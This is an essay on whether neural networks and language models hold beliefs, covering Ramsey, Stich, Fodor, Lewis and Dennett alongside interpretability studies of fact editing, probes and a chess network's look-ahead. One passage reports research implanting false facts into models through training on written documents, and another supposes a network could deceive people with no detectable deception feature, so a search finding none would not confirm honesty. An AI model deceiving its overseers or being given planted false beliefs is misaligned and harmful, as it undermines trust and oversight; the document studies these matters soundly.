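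The network also correctly classified two propositions that weren't in its training set, "Cats have legs" as true and "Cats have scales" as false. If it believes that cats have legs, nobody added that belief as a separate item.

They then trained Network B in the same way on the same list plus one more proposition, "Fish have eggs". In a semantic network, the difference would be one extra node and its links. Networks A and B differed in many places, and no single difference could be identified as the added belief. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because two networks that start from different random weights can end up very different even if they learn the same list. A better test would be to train Network A further on the new proposition and see how much had to change.

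Ramsey and colleagues also use the two networks to argue about whether people who share a belief form a kind. Folk psychology treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a group we can discover generalisations about. Networks A and B both store the information that dogs have fur, and so would any number of other networks trained on slightly longer or shorter lists. But Ramsey and colleagues say that, apart from giving the right answer, these networks have nothing in common that can be described in the theory of neural networks. They call such a collection "a chaotically disjunctive set".

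### What would follow for beliefs

The thesis is that if models of this kind give the right account of human belief and memory, then there are no beliefs. Ramsey and colleagues don't argue that the models are right, and they point out that someone who finds it absurd to deny that people have beliefs can use the same argument against the models. They limit the thesis to networks that meet three conditions. The network's information must be widely distributed over its weights. Its hidden units must be "subsymbolic", a word they take from Paul Smolensky, whose *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988) proposed that the numbers in such a network stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. And its builders must offer it as a theory of how people think that competes with other psychological theories, rather than as an account of the hardware that runs another theory's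 processes.

Critics objected that such a tiny network could never be scaled up to thousands of propositions. Language models largely refute that objection, since they are also trained networks with distributed information and can answer questions about a vast range of facts. But this doesn't make them good theories of human memory. Henry can learn where the keys are by being told once, while retraining a network on a new fact usually takes many examples. A language model's resemblance to people matters less when we ask whether the model itself has beliefs, because we are then studying the network itself and not using it as a theory of something else.

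Even if folk psychology is wrong about beliefs, beliefs might still exist. When Copernicus rejected Ptolemy's theory of the planets, he didn't conclude that there were no planets. But when chemists rejected the theory that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, they concluded that there was no phlogiston. Ramsey and colleagues say that no general rule separates the two kinds of case. They think beliefs would turn out not to exist, like phlogiston, because nothing in networks like theirs is similar enough to a belief. William Lycan thought that the word "belief" would turn out to refer to some inner state that carries information, even if most of what people say about beliefs is false. Ramsey and colleagues replied that by the same reasoning phlogiston exists and is really oxygen.

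Stich later withdrew this reply. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, he says no theory of reference is correct for such cases, so the claim that there are no beliefs is probably neither true nor false. If he is right, finding that a network lacks separate beliefs would show how its memory works but wouldn't settle whether to say it believes anything.

### Shared units and separate effects

Some critics replied that the beliefs might be separate in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many addresses in a computer's memory, yet someone who knows the system can erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues admit that their argument would be seriously threatened if somebody discovered such an arrangement in their networks, but they think it is up to the critics to find one.

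The word processor and Network A both spread information out, but only the network uses the same numbers to store many propositions, which is called superpositional storage. If storing one proposition raises a weight by 0.4 and storing another raises it by 0.3, the weight rises by 0.7, and that total doesn't record the two contributions. In *The Causal and Explanatory Role of Information Stored in Connectionist Networks*, Haybron (2000) defends explanations that cite particular pieces of stored information, and argues that any difficulty with them comes from superposition, not from the information being spread out.

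Others looked for beliefs in the activations. Each proposition given to Network A, such as "Dogs have fur", produces a different pattern of activation in its four hidden units. Andy Clark, a philosopher sympathetic to neural networks, favoured this level of description. *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism* (Stich, 1994) says that much of Clark's writing suggests these hidden patterns represent the network's inputs. Two networks with different weights might then still have something in common if they group their inputs in similar ways, as Elman's network grouped nouns and verbs. Stich objects that the patterns change gradually during training, and that Clark doesn't say when they begin to represent something or when they misrepresent it.

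Ramsey and colleagues had already raised a different problem for this proposal. Most people have believed for years that kangaroos are marsupials, though they seldom think about it. An activation pattern exists only while the network is processing the relevant input, and a network can't have thousands of them at once. The network's disposition to produce the pattern would last, so the belief might be that disposition instead. They reply that the dispositions in Network A all depend on the same weights, so it is hard to see how one could be active on some occasion while another was inactive. Clouseau's beliefs about the hotel and the train can be separated this way, since either can be active without the other.

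Beliefs that share units can still have separate effects. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, take the argument to be that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, every representation they encode is active too. They built a network as a counterexample. As a simple illustration, suppose the same two units have activations (1, 1) for "the train no longer runs" and (1, −1) for "the hotel is closed". A later unit with a weight of 0.5 on each connection receives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 from the first pattern and 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 from the second, so only the belief about the train affects it. This answers the point about sharing, but only for activations. A defender of the original argument could still say that nothing in the weights corresponds to the lasting belief, or that representations that can be separated this cleanly aren't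 distributed in the relevant sense.

Clark also proposed a test that doesn't require finding a separate state. A belief caused an action if the person wouldn't have acted that way without it. Someone who sees a car crash and dials 999 wouldn't have dialled without believing that there had been a crash, but would have dialled without believing that cats have fur. Stich objects using the Clouseau example. Suppose Clouseau actually reasoned from his belief about the train. Without that belief, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly rule out the belief about the train as a cause. Such cases are common, because people often have several reasons for the same conclusion.

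The closest Network A comes to an inference is its answer that cats have legs. To find out whether this depended on "Dogs have legs" or "Cats have paws", a researcher could retrain the network without each in turn. If it still got the answer right both times, she would face Stich's problem. In a larger network that works through intermediate steps, she could do better by recording the activations. If a pattern for the train appeared on the way to the conclusion and no pattern for the hotel did, she could remove the train pattern and prevent the hotel pattern from appearing. If the conclusion then disappeared, she would have good evidence of what the network had reasoned from, even though another reason was available to it.

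Smolensky replied to the argument about kinds in *On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology* (1991), which he subtitled "A case for belief". There is at least one property that all the networks storing "Dogs have fur" share, and mathematics can describe it. In a network with no hidden units, the answer depends on whether

**w** · **x** + *b* > *t*

where **x** is the code for the proposition, **w** is the list of weights, *b* is the bias and *t* is the threshold for answering "true". For a given proposition, this inequality divides all the possible settings of the weights and bias into two regions with a flat boundary between them. The networks that accept "Dogs have fur" are all on one side, and a network that accepts ten propositions is where ten such regions overlap. Hidden units make the regions' shapes more complicated, but Networks A and B would still both lie in the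 region for "Dogs have fur". This makes the networks less of a chaotic collection, although membership of the region amounts to giving the right answer. It doesn't help with Clouseau, because a network's position in the space is responsible for all its answers.

### Does everyday psychology care how the network is built?

Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, accepts that folk psychology treats beliefs as inner causes but denies that it implies anything about how they are built. Her main objection is to Ramsey and colleagues' step from the claim that the network has no separate part for a proposition to the claim that its representation of the proposition can't cause anything. This follows only if a representation needs its own part to have effects, and they don't argue for that.

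She compares beliefs with the gene for sickle-cell anaemia. Geneticists say that the gene causes the disease. The chemical structure that makes up the gene is unlikely to be a significant unit in biochemistry and may never appear in its laws, but this doesn't make the geneticists wrong. Similarly, a belief could be a separate cause in everyday psychology even if what makes it up looks arbitrary in a description of weights and units. The comparison removes an obstacle, but somebody would still have to explain how to tell which belief was at work in a network, whereas geneticists can already tell who carries the gene and follow its effects.

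Like Chalmers, Egan connects lasting beliefs with the weights and active ones with the activations, and she sees no need for a single account of both. Models that store sentences need a similar division, because a person believes far more than any such model could store.

Egan cites research on children as evidence about folk psychology. By the age of six or seven, children understand belief, desire and intention and use them to explain what people do, but nothing suggests that they have opinions on whether a belief has its own place in the brain. Egan's account still requires a believer's behaviour to come from inner states of the right kind, so a robot that behaved exactly like a person because Martians were moving its limbs by remote control would have no beliefs of its own.

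In *The Architectural Nonchalance of Commonsense Psychology*, Bogdan presents a similar point as a dilemma. If folk psychology requires only that something implements beliefs, as paper transactions implement payments, then a distributed network might implement them, and no discovery about networks threatens folk psychology. Networks do threaten it if it requires the machinery itself to be divided up as beliefs are, but Bogdan finds no good evidence that it requires this.

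Stich complained in a 1994 review of Clark's book that philosophers on every side, including himself, had tried to settle what ordinary people are committed to without doing experiments. Experiments on folk physics had produced surprises, and experiments on folk psychology might too. The examples suggest that people assume Clouseau's question has an answer. It is much less clear that they assume anything about where in his head the answer is.

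### Moving the Eiffel Tower to Rome

Ramsey and colleagues could only inspect a few dozen numbers and find nothing that looked like a belief. Later researchers tried to locate single facts in much larger networks by experiment. Chalmers describes the best-known attempt, in which Meng and colleagues (2022) looked for "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" in a language model called GPT-J. Their method, causal tracing, has three steps:

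1. They gave the model "The Eiffel Tower is in ..." and recorded its activations as it answered "Paris".
2. They ran it again with the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" corrupted, so that it no longer answered "Paris".
3. They put back the original activations a few at a time, to see which ones brought "Paris" back.

Activations at the last word in the last layer had the largest effect, as expected, since the answer comes directly from them. But certain activations in a middle layer also had a large effect, so the researchers inferred that this layer was important for storing the fact. They then adjusted the layer's weights to make the model answer "Rome". The altered model also advised people who wanted to see the Eiffel Tower to fly to Rome, which a change to one memorised sentence wouldn't explain.

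The change was limited, however. When the prompt was "Rome has a tower called ...", the model did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers also reports that such methods seem sensitive to words rather than concepts, with "cheese" and "fromage" handled separately. Someone who had come to believe that the Eiffel Tower was in Rome would probably mention it when asked about towers there, even though people also have trouble recalling some things in reverse, such as the alphabet. The experiment seems to have changed what follows the tower's name in a range of contexts, which is less than changing a belief about the tower.

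A perfect edit is also hard to define. Egan points out that a person who forgets he unplugged the phone also forgets that he unplugged something, and that nobody can reach him by phone. So beliefs don't strictly come and go one at a time. A model that believed the Eiffel Tower was in Rome should also put it in Italy and leave it out of a walk along the Seine, but should still give its correct height. An edit that changes only the sentence the researchers trained the model on probably hasn't changed a belief, and one that also changes answers about Big Ben hasn't isolated a single belief.

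### Implanted facts

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deeply models take up false facts that researchers implant. They compared several techniques, including editing particular weights, giving instructions in the prompt, and further training on documents that a language model had written as if the false fact were true. To measure depth, they checked whether the fact affected answers to related questions, such as rough numerical estimates that depend on it only through several steps of reasoning. They also checked whether the model stuck to the fact when someone challenged it or asked it to examine its own answer. Finally, they used linear probes to compare the model's activations for the implanted fact with those for facts it had learned in the ordinary way.

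Prompting and targeted edits didn't implant facts deeply. Training on documents often did, and the implanted facts then behaved much like the model's ordinary knowledge. This training worked less well for claims that contradicted basic facts about the world. Those claims were fragile, and probes could distinguish them from genuine knowledge.

The method that worked best didn't depend on finding where a fact was stored, which fits the view that a model's knowledge of a fact is spread over many weights and tied to much of its other knowledge. The difficulty with claims that clash with what the model already knows also fits this view. But the method's success isn't proof, because a large set of documents also teaches a model much more about a fact than a single edited sentence does.

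The result is more encouraging for beliefs than Network A was. Researchers can give a model one new belief-like disposition, which lasts and affects its reasoning in appropriate ways, without retraining it on everything else. The example of Henry's keys required something like this. But researchers can't yet identify the part of the model that holds the new belief.

### Binding concepts together

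Belinda Li and colleagues (2021) looked for propositions in a network's activations. They gave the network short descriptions of imaginary worlds, including sentences such as "The key is in the chest". They then trained probes to detect from the activations whether particular propositions were true in those worlds, for example that the chest contained the key. The probes had some success, but each works only for a proposition the researchers chose in advance.

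Suppose a model reads that Greg lives in Italy and Maria lives in Japan. A list of the active concepts would include Greg, Maria, Italy and Japan, and it would be the same if Greg lived in Japan and Maria in Italy. To recover the propositions, a researcher has to find out which name goes with which country. Chalmers describes a method for this by Feng and colleagues (2024). One probe finds the names in the text and another finds the countries. A third, the binding probe, matches each name to its country, and the method combines the results into propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy".

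The binding probe relies on earlier work by Feng and Steinhardt, who found that the vectors for bound concepts have the same values in one part of activation space. As a simplified example, suppose two of the numbers in each vector act as a tag. If the tag is (1, 0) for Greg and Italy and (0, 1) for Maria and Japan, the probe can match each person to the right country however much the rest of the vectors differ. A researcher could then swap the two countries' tags and check whether the model answers that Greg lives in Japan.

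This is some progress on what Ramsey and colleagues thought was missing, because researchers can find the parts of a proposition in the network and put them back together. The same probes also work for combinations of names and countries that nobody listed beforehand. But they find what the model has taken from a text it is reading, which the model may not believe. The text could be a novel, or Nora might have typed, "My sister wrongly thinks that Greg lives in Italy." A probe that output "Greg lives in Italy" in both cases would have found a proposition without identifying the model's attitude to it.

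### Logging thoughts

Chalmers calls the attempt to explain AI systems by their attitudes to propositions "propositional interpretability". Its central challenge, he says, is to build a "thought log" that records these attitudes, which he would like researchers to do. The logging system would work from facts about a network's computation and perhaps some facts about its surroundings. A full log may be impossible, because anyone who believes that the door is open arguably also believes that the door is open or the Moon is made of cheese, along with endless other propositions of this kind. Chalmers suggests listing only the active or most important attitudes, or letting people query the log.

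Researchers could already make a simpler kind of log by connecting a sparse autoencoder to a language model and recording which features are active at every token. Some of those features would stand for concepts, but as with *kill* and *humans*, a list of active concepts wouldn't show which proposition the model was representing, or whether the model believed it. Chalmers suggests that binding probes could help turn concepts into propositions, but he says there is a long way to go, and it isn't clear that current methods detect goals and probabilities at all.

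A thought log doesn't need a separate part of the network for every entry. Chalmers holds that a system can have propositional attitudes even if it isn't built around them, so "believes that Paris is the capital of France" could be a correct entry because of facts about the whole network. He would also like reason logging, a more ambitious version that would link each attitude to the earlier ones that led to it. A reason log would have to show whether a model in Clouseau's position had reasoned from the hotel or from the train.

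## Does "it believes that p" name an inner state or a role?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett once heard a chess programmer criticise a rival's program by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The programmer added that you could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. Dennett observed that none of the program's many explicit representations meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The habit came from the way the program's instructions worked together.

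The programmer's remark is false on the descriptive reading, because it reports an inner state with that content and the program has none. It is true on the functional reading, because the program plays as someone with that opinion would. An opponent can also use the remark to prepare for the queen without knowing anything about the code.

Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, adds that whether the machine has the missing state depends on what it constructs while running, not on the text of its program. Suppose that, in certain circumstances, one instruction makes the machine adopt the goal of bringing out its highest-rated piece. The instruction doesn't mention the queen, but if those circumstances usually arise early in the game, the machine will keep constructing the goal of bringing out the queen. The remark would then be true on both readings. Cummins sets this case aside as boring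 and assumes, as Dennett presumably intended, that the machine never constructs such a goal.

### Defining two terms at once

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. Similarly, an alarm clock can contain springs or a chip. The view became popular as behaviourism declined. Behaviourists wanted psychology to study behaviour without reference to inner states, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jerry A. Fodor* names Fodor, Hilary Putnam and Noam Chomsky among their influential critics in the 1960s.

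It is difficult to define a belief by behaviour alone. Nora's belief that the door is open makes her get up and shut it only if she wants it shut, so the definition of the belief has to mention that desire. The desire, in turn, makes her get up only if she believes the door is open, so its definition has to mention the belief.

The philosopher David Lewis published a way out of this circle in 1970 and applied it to mental terms in 1972. He started with a theory that uses the terms. Here is a very small one, called T:

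- An open door in front of a person's eyes causes a belief.
- A drop in the temperature of the person's skin causes a desire.
- The belief and the desire together, but neither on its own, cause the person to get up and shut the door.

T can be written as T(belief, desire). Lewis's method replaces the two mental terms with variables, which gives "there are *x* and *y* such that T(*x*, *y*)". In full, there are *x* and *y* such that an open door causes *x*, cold skin causes *y*, and *x* and *y* together, but neither alone, make the person shut the door. This sentence, called a Ramsey sentence after the philosopher Frank Ramsey, contains no mental words. If exactly one pair of states fits it, the belief is the *x* in that pair and the desire is the *y*. Each definition describes the other state only by its causes and effects, so the definitions aren't circular.

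Lewis's own T was much longer. It contained all the commonplaces about the mind, and he allowed a pair of states to count if it nearly fit them.

Lewis's method requires more than the right behaviour. Before its extra training, the office heating network went straight from a drop in temperature to a radiator command. If, according to T, two states must combine to produce the command, then no *x* and *y* in that network satisfy T, however sensibly the radiators behave. So the functional reading has a weaker version, about patterns of behaviour, and a stronger one, about the causal organisation that produces them.

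The chess program shows how the two versions differ. Someone who thinks that bringing the queen out early wins games would keep her queen at home if she were trying to lose to her nephew. If the programmers reversed the program's aim, it might also keep its queen at home, or it might still bring the queen out early. The remark about the rival program was based only on games that program played to win, so it fits the weaker version but doesn't show whether the stronger one is true.

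### The job and whoever does it

"The caretaker" can mean a job or the person who does it. "The caretaker has to live near the office" is about the job, and "The caretaker has a cold" is about the person. Functionalists disagree in a similar way about the word "belief". According to role functionalism, to believe something is to be in some state or other that does a certain job. According to realiser functionalism, which was Lewis's view, the belief is the state that does the job.

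Suppose one of Nora's brain states and one of a network's activation patterns both play the role of the belief that the door is open. On the role version, "belief" refers to the property they share of having a state with this role. On Lewis's version, it refers to a pattern of neural firing in Nora and a pattern of numbers in the network. Lewis wanted this result because he thought mental states were brain states. Common sense would specify the role, and neuroscientists would find out which brain state played it.

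Lewis's version restores part of the descriptive reading. It takes "Nora believes that the door is open" to pick out an inner state, though the sentence describes that state only by its role. The descriptive reading also says that the state has the content *the door is open*, and functionalists disagree about whether playing the role is enough to give it that content.

Dennett (1988), in *Review of Fodor, Psychosemantics*, quotes Fodor as accepting that a state is a belief because of its connections to inputs, outputs and other mental states, but denying that these connections make it the belief *that p*. Fodor thought that content came mainly from a causal link to the thing represented. Dennett sides with philosophers who think a state's role also explains its content, and he considers this functionalism's main attraction. He points out that, on Fodor's view, the thought that three is a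 prime number could be somebody's entire mental life, a consequence Fodor was willing to accept. It is hard to see what would make that state a thought about three if the person couldn't count to four.

The disagreement affects what an engineer has to look for. If Fodor is right, she could tell from a pattern's role that it works as a belief rather than a goal, but she would still have to investigate its causes to find out what the belief was about. If Dennett is right, a full account of the pattern's role would answer both questions, and Lewis's version would differ very little from the descriptive reading.

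### Fodor's demand for stored beliefs

Fodor also thought that people think in an inner code with a grammar, the language of thought. In an example from Egan, to believe that Clinton is a Democrat is to stand in a certain computational relation to an inner sentence that means *Clinton is a Democrat*. Fodor pictured this relation as having the sentence in a "belief box", with desires in another box.

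Spitzer (2016), in *Tacit Representations and Artificial Intelligence*, explains why the grammar is useful. Someone who thinks that Socrates is short and Socrates is ugly can infer that Socrates is short. If the first thought is a sentence made of two smaller ones joined by "and", a mechanism can make this inference by dropping the second part, without any information about Socrates.

Fodor's slogan was "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, explains how Fodor dealt with apparent exceptions. People freely ascribe to one another beliefs that nobody has ever put into words, even silently. Fodor accepted this but denied that such beliefs explain what anyone does. He compared them to impure water. People called many liquids "water" before chemists found that H₂O was what quenched thirst, and the other cases then came to seem derivative.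 Similarly, he expected psychologists to find that explicitly stored beliefs were what made explanations by belief work.

But a system can't store every rule it follows. Suppose a machine stores "The door is open" and "If the door is open, the hall is cold". To conclude that the hall is cold, it has to apply a rule for combining them. If it also had to store that rule and look it up, it would need another rule for applying it, and so on without end. At some point the machine must be built to go from one state to the next without looking up a rule. Fodor accepted this. He thought the contents of thoughts have to be explicit if they are to cause anything, but the rules for getting from one thought to another can be part of the machinery.

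The chess program is not a counterexample to Fodor's view. According to Chandler, Fodor took bringing the queen out early to be procedural knowledge, a matter of how the program does things. The program could explicitly represent where the pieces stood and be built so that it brought its queen out early.

Fodor's distinction is easier to apply to a 1970s chess program than to a trained network. The chess program's programmers kept its data separate from its instructions, but in a network the same weights hold the information that Paris is the capital of France and determine how the network processes a question about it. Chandler notes that philosophers generally don't want to count connection weights as explicit representations, because the system can't reason with their contents or judge whether they are true. If these philosophers are right, a language model could have explicit thoughts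 in its activations, but none of its lasting beliefs would meet Fodor's requirement.

### What a program does without saying so

Cummins thinks it is reasonable to describe a system by information it never represents, provided we ask where that information is. He finds three possible answers.

The order in which a program does things can carry information. Suppose a program for finding faults in electrical circuits checks the capacitors only after finding that the power supply works. If it is now checking the capacitors, the power supply must be working, and the program doesn't need to record this anywhere. The chess program could bring its queen out early for a similar reason. Suppose it considers its least valuable pieces first and moves on to the queen only if it finds no acceptable move. Although this order looks like a way to keep the queen at home, it can have the opposite effect if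 the program scores moves by how aggressive they are. Hardly any move with a lesser piece will score well in the opening, so the program will reach the queen far too soon.

Other information is partly in the surroundings. Cummins could direct a visitor to his house by telling her to take two lefts and a right and stop opposite a certain parked car. The directions contain no address, and she couldn't work one out from them without a map or a walk, but they are still wrong if they lead her to the bus depot. Similarly, the chess program might have poor tactics for controlling the centre of the board. Good opponents exploit this until only the queen can protect the program's knights. In that case, Cummins says, bringing out the queen is really the opponent's goal.

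The third possibility is that the program contains the instruction "If it is early in the game, deploy the queen". Cummins denies that this instruction is the belief, because the machine carries it out without representing it, much as a rubber band stretches when pulled without representing a rule about stretching. There may be a copy of the program on a disk, but that copy is read by the software that runs the chess program, not by the chess program itself.

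Cummins supports this with the difference between an expert repairer and a novice. The novice believes that an appliance won't start if it is unplugged, and infers from this that she should check the plug. The expert has the rule "If it doesn't start, check the plug" and needs no reasoning. The expert will be faster, and the two will make different kinds of mistake. Even if both represent what they know, they know different things. If the expert's rule becomes an instruction that a machine merely carries out, Cummins no longer counts it as knowledge.

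For Cummins, a system believes something only if it has a representation that it can use as a premise in reasoning and can assess against evidence. The chess program's record of where the pieces stand comes close to this, since the program reasons from it and, if it can learn, may also correct it. So the program may have something like beliefs about the board, but it has none about when the queen should come out, because it has no comparable representation of that.

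These conditions are themselves about a state's role, so the programmer's remark is true only on an undemanding functional reading. A player who thought the queen should come out early might mention it when explaining a move and might change her mind after ten bad defeats, but the rival program would do neither.

### Explicit, implicit and tacit

Dennett's own classification, which Chandler quotes from a 1982 essay, also has three parts. A system represents something explicitly if the right part of it contains a meaningful physical structure, such as a formula, and the system has some mechanism for reading it. It represents implicitly whatever follows logically from what it represents explicitly. Tacit representation helps to explain what the system does but is neither explicit nor implicit. For example, a pocket calculator gives answers that obey the rules of arithmetic without consulting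 a statement of those rules.

Implicit representation seems to need help from one of the other two before it can affect behaviour. Chandler discusses an example of Dennett's in which four people have learned different things, all of which imply the same fact about a murder in Trafalgar Square. All four will give the same answer if asked about that fact. But Chandler points out that each of them can work out the answer at that point, and by then it is explicit.

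Tacit representation could easily include too much. The planets obey Kepler's laws, but nobody wants to say that the planets represent those laws. Fodor explained that no state representing the laws helps cause the planets' motion. That explanation would also rule out the calculator, so Chandler proposes another test, based on functions. If a behaviour has a function, the system tacitly believes that the conditions the behaviour needs to work are present, and it tacitly desires the result. Planets have no such beliefs or desires because their motion has no function. Some fungi trap and strangle roundworms that brush against them, and on this view the fungus tacitly desires to kill the worm.

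Chandler concludes that the chess program tacitly wants its queen out early. This doesn't fit the version in which the program's author ranked the pieces to keep the queen at home and failed. Bringing the queen out early was never the function of that ranking, so Chandler's definition seems to imply that the program tacitly wants to keep its queen back. But an opponent needs to know that the queen will come out early. The programmer's remark was useful because it described what the program did, whatever the program's author had intended.

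Spitzer defends tacit representation with Barbara Webb's research on crickets. A female cricket finds a male of her species by his song. Her breathing tube transmits sound best at the frequency of that song, and each burst of it makes her turn and walk a little way towards the source, so she doesn't need to recognise the song, work out where it is coming from or plan a route. The philosopher Andy Clark doubted that anything in this process deserved to be called an internal representation. Spitzer replies that whatever conveys information is a representation of some sort, so the cricket's must be tacit. This reply is open to William Ramsey's complaint about the firing pin of a gun, which also conveys information. It seems better to reserve "tacit representation" for cases like the calculator's, where the system is supposed to meet a standard, such as the rules of arithmetic.

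### Is there a feature for everything a network does?

If some of what a network knows is tacit, researchers can't find all of it by listing features. There is good evidence that networks represent many things as directions in activation space, and that sparse autoencoders can find some of those directions. The strong feature hypothesis makes the more ambitious claim that a network computes everything through such directions, and that each one has a meaning people can state. A long enough list of features would then describe the network completely. The hypothesis appeals to people worried about safety because they could search the list for features such as deception.

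In 2024 interpretability researchers, including some who work on sparse autoencoders, attacked the hypothesis and argued that researchers often rely on it without defending it. One of their arguments uses Dennett's idea of tacit representation. A network that moves its knights correctly might look up a rule about knights, or it might instead have many small mechanisms that together produce legal knight moves. Similarly, a chess engine might choose one move over another because a search through thousands of continuations gave that move a better average score. The engine stores the scores, but it may contain no statement of why the move is better.

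Even an explicit feature may have no meaning that researchers would recognise. A program that repeats an operation ten times needs a counter, which tracks the repetitions but doesn't stand for anything in the program's input or output. If a network had such a counter, a researcher who looked only at the texts that activated it would probably fail to label it.

A longer list can also be a worse description. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes separately, using six features. A large enough autoencoder might instead learn nine features, one for each combination, such as "red square". Its list would be longer but would not show that the network represents colour and shape separately.

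The main practical worry is that a network might act toward a goal that no part of it represents. Bacteria behave in ways that help them reproduce, though no part of a bacterium represents reproduction as its goal. Similarly, a network might deceive people through the combined effect of many mechanisms. If so, finding no feature for deception would be poor evidence that the network was honest.

One reply is that no experiment could distinguish a network without features for some ability from one whose features people can't interpret. The critics answered that researchers could look for a structure that has a clear function but isn't a single direction. For example, a network might represent the days of the week as points on a circle, which takes two dimensions. A defender could widen the definition of "feature" to include circles, but the hypothesis would rule out less each time. Other researchers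 reported that adding a direction for a concept often failed to change a model's behaviour as expected. This is weak evidence against the hypothesis, since they may have chosen the wrong directions.

There are also reasons to expect explicit features in some places. If a layer has to make a yes-or-no decision, the simplest way is to divide activation space with a flat boundary, and the direction perpendicular to that boundary is then a feature. Keeping colours and shapes in separate parts of the space also helps a network that has to combine them freely.

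Dennett's review of Fodor gives another reason to start with the strong hypothesis, even if it is false. He writes that geneticists learned a great deal by treating genes as expressions in a language of inheritance, realised in pieces of DNA. This was an oversimplification, but they might never have discovered its faults without trying it. This argument justifies looking for features, but it wouldn't justify calling a network safe because the search found nothing.

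### Moves that a chess network has yet to make

Chess also provides some of the best evidence that networks contain explicit representations that nobody programmed in. Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, removed the search and tested whether the network looks ahead on its own. The network is a 15-layer transformer that treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so each square has its own activations in every layer.

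They began with 900,000 chess puzzles, removed those that a weaker network could solve and kept about 22,500 that Leela's network solved. In one of them, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook moves to h4 for checkmate. The researchers count both players' moves, so the rook's move is the third. If the network chooses the knight move because it allows the rook's move, something about h4 should affect its choice.

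To test this, they made a small change to the board that altered the best move. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered board into the network while it was processing the original. Copying the activations for the third move's destination in layer 10 reduced the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average. The log odds are the natural logarithm of the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a fall of 1.88 would reduce a probability of 50 per cent to 13 per cent. Among the other squares, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55.

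A single number in the attention mechanism often carries information from the third move's destination to the first move's. There are about 1.5 million such numbers, and setting just this one to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe trained to predict the third move's destination from the activations was right 92 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for probes trained on a random network.

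The network also has parts that seem to hold the rules tacitly. Of its 360 attention heads (the separate units of its attention mechanism), 22 mostly connect squares that are a knight's move apart, and others do the same for bishops and rooks. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from passing on information from the third move's destination, the log odds of the best move fell by at least 1.5 in 60 per cent of the puzzles tested. This resembles Fodor's division of labour, since the network has identifiable states for particular future moves, while the way each piece moves seems to be built into the connections.

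The evidence is limited because Jenner and colleagues chose positions where looking ahead was likely to be necessary, and they didn't work out the network's whole procedure. It is also unclear what attitude the state involves. The rook move might be something like a plan, or it might be a possibility that makes the knight move attractive. The network chooses one move at a time and starts again from the new position, so nothing commits it to playing the rook move later.

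Cruz (2025) followed up this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found effects from the fifth and seventh moves as well, although a probe could seldom identify the seventh. The results varied a great deal with the type of puzzle. One attention head mattered most in puzzles where the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, but it played a weaker role in other puzzles. Cruz also studied 609 puzzles to see whether the network considered alternative lines of play. Disrupting the squares involved in one line often made the network choose the other, which suggests that it had represented both.

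Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that the network can look ahead correctly and still play the wrong move. They applied the network's final step to the activations of earlier layers, to see which move it would have played at each stage. In 8,648 puzzles, an earlier layer's activations gave the winning move but the final output was a different one. Probes could still read the third move in these puzzles with up to 79 per cent accuracy, and interfering with the look-ahead mechanism still made the winning move less probable. The network also estimates each side's chances of winning. When given the positions after both moves, it rated the position after the winning move higher 97 per cent of the time.

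This is the reverse of Dennett's example. His chess program behaved as if it had an opinion that it didn't represent, whereas Leela's network represents the winning line but doesn't play it. Someone who says the network "knows" the winning move can cite an inner state as evidence, but someone who watches only its moves would disagree. On the stronger functional reading, the answer is mixed, because the state has some of the right effects but other parts of the network outweigh them.

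Sandmann and colleagues think a learned preference for safe play outweighs them. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of these puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead. When they adjusted the activations so that the opponent's threats had less influence on the network's play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had got wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had solved before.

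Saying that the network thinks it should play safe may be another case like the queen. The researchers calculated their adjustment from its effect on the final choice of move, so its success shows that the preference can be weakened, but not that the network contains a state with the content *I should play safe*. Sandmann and colleagues say that they can't yet describe how the preference is implemented.

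## Does the intentional stance find beliefs or only useful patterns?

Someone playing against Leela's network can predict quiet moves by treating it as a cautious player and asking what such a player would do. They don't need to know whether any state inside the network favours safety. Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that only the success of such predictions can confirm that something has beliefs, whether it is a person or a machine.

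### Three ways to predict a machine

Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, had already distinguished three stances, or ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, people use what they know about the thing's material and the laws of nature, as when they see that a branch will break under snow. From the design stance, they assume that the thing will work as designed. This lets them tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at the dial, but to predict what the clock will do when full of liquid helium, they would need the physical stance. From the intentional stance, they treat the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

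Each step makes prediction easier and adds a way to be wrong. A design-stance prediction fails if the clock is broken. An intentional-stance prediction also fails if a system works as designed but the design is poor, as when a chess computer overlooks the best move. People accept this risk because the best chess programs are too complicated to predict any other way.

The procedure for the intentional stance has four steps:

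1. Decide to treat the thing as a rational agent.
2. Work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation and purpose.
3. Work out which desires it ought to have, on the same basis.
4. Predict that it will act to get what it wants in the light of what it believes.

Suppose a mouse can see a cat by the left-hand hole and cheese by the right-hand one. It ought to believe that the cat is on the left and the cheese on the right, and it ought to want to eat and to stay alive. So we can predict that it will go right without knowing anything about mouse brains.

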